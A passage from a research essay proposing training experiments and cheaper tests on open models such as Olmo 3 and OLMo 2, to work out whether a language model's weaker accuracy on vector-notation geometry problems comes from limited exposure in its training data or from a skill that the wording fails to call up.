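| Too little practice | 60 and 46 | 75 and 63 | 53 and 53 |
| Intrinsic cost | 53 and 53 | 69 and 69 | 60 and 46 |
| Skill not called up | 60 and 46 | 75 and 75 | 53 and 53 |

If exposure matters, A should do better in corpus 1 and B in corpus 2. If only the amount of work an encoding takes matters, they should do equally well in both. The post-training test distinguishes a lack of practice from a failure to use a skill the model already has. Problems in prose can teach a model to write out its working but not what "fep" means, so if the gap closes, the model must already have learned how to use the rare notation.

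Real results would probably fall between the rows. For example, if the gap shrank from 14 points to 5 after post-training, that would suggest that lack of practice and failure to call up the skill both contributed. Lack of practice and the length of a notation may also multiply each other's effects, as the argument about errors per step implies. Researchers could test this by making the long notation rare in one more corpus. If they do multiply, the gap there should be larger than the sum of the two separate effects.

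The experiment needs several model sizes because a gap in the smallest model alone might only mean that it is too small to learn a rare notation. It also needs repeated runs because training the same model twice on the same text in the same order can give different results. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) found such differences and attributes them to how the work is divided among processors.

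*The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024) describes the closest existing experiment, which trained models on English and a clone of English that shared no vocabulary with it. When the two were equally common, the models carried little over from one to the other. With an unequal mix, they did better than models trained on one language alone, and their internal representations of the two languages were more alike. Models might likewise carry over what they learn from a common notation to a rare one, which would make the gap smaller than exposure alone would suggest. Training on a further corpus with 1 million tokens of notation B and none of A would show how much smaller. The benefit of an unequal mix was less clear with English and French, so models might not carry much over between vectors and prose.

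Another study, *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026), shows why the notations should be new to the model. English allows both "gave the book to her" and "gave her the book", but many verbs appear mostly in one form. The study fine-tuned GPT-2 on text in which the usual form of ten such verbs was three times as frequent, and a score for how strongly that form blocks the other rose by 0.73. Tripling the unusual form lowered the score by only 0.29. The same change in frequency had a larger effect when it matched what GPT-2 had learned in pretraining than when it went against it. Swapping prose and vectors in an existing model would have the same problem.

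The experiment couldn't prove what caused Claude Haiku 4.5's 14-point gap, but it would give an estimate of $b$. Anyone with a count of vector geometry in real training data could then work out whether the difference in exposure is large enough to produce that gap.

### Cheaper tests on open models

Training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on several corpora is beyond most university budgets. One partial test that needs no training is to give Olmo 3 only the vector problems, count the worked examples of each problem's method in Olmo 3's training corpus, and compare accuracy on common and rare methods among problems whose solutions have the same number of steps. Because all the problems use the same encoding, the encoding can't explain any difference in accuracy. If accuracy is no higher for the common methods, a shortage of worked examples becomes a less likely cause of the vector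 gap. If it is higher, the common methods may still be easier in some way that the step count misses.

American and European number formats swap the roles of the comma and the full stop, and English text mostly uses the first format while German text mostly uses the second. Researchers could therefore compare a model trained mainly on English text with a similar one trained mainly on German text. If exposure causes the gap between the formats, the German model should do better with the European format. This would be good evidence that exposure can matter when two encodings take equal work to process, but the result might not extend to vector problems, which require much more than reading a decimal comma.

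A third option is to retrain a model briefly on edited text. Nadkarni and colleagues took saved copies of OLMo 2 from early in training and picked out facts the model had just learned. In the latest stretch of training text, they replaced the documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, then trained the model on that stretch again. This took 500 steps for the 1-billion-parameter model and 150 for the 7-billion one. Accuracy on those facts fell, but it stayed between 31 and 67 points above the score from always giving the most common answer. To prevent the learning completely, they had to replace every document that mentioned either half, which was between 17 and 44 per cent of the text. Accuracy on other facts barely changed.

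For geometry, researchers could convert vector passages to coordinates instead of deleting them, which would keep the subject matter the same. Nadkarni and colleagues did something similar when they reversed the gender of pronouns in documents about certain professions, which reduced the model's gender bias. If vector accuracy fell after the edit, that would be direct evidence that the training text was a cause. If it didn't fall, that would be much weaker evidence against a cause, since the model would keep whatever it had learned from earlier text. The researchers would also have to start from a copy of the model saved late in training, because a copy saved after a few thousand steps probably can't solve vector problems at all.

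Midtraining is a better place for a swap, and Wang and colleagues have already tried one there. They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout 10 billion tokens of Olmo 3's midtraining text, then retrained the 7-billion-parameter model from the same starting point. When they forced answers to MATH-500 problems to begin with "Chicken", the model trained on the original text solved 2.4 per cent, often because it started writing about chickens or nuggets. The model trained on the edited text solved 37.2 per cent, nearly the same as the 38.3 per cent it solved when its answers began with "Okay".

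Neither word makes a problem easier, so the difference comes from the training text, where the edit changed only the word before the mathematics. The result therefore supports the view that wording triggers a skill, and it shows that training data can determine which wording does so. A similar edit to an instruction had a smaller effect. When told to "Think duck duck goose", a model trained on the original text solved 6 per cent of the problems, while one trained on text with "duck duck goose" in place of "step by step" solved 17 per cent.

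These edits changed how an answer begins or what an instruction says, but the problems kept their usual encoding. The next step would be to swap vectors and coordinates throughout the same 10 billion tokens and test the model on both. If the gap between the two narrowed or reversed, exposure would be the obvious cause. If it stayed the same, pretraining might still be responsible, because "Okay" still worked after the researchers removed it from the midtraining text and lost its effect only when they used it to introduce questions instead of answers.
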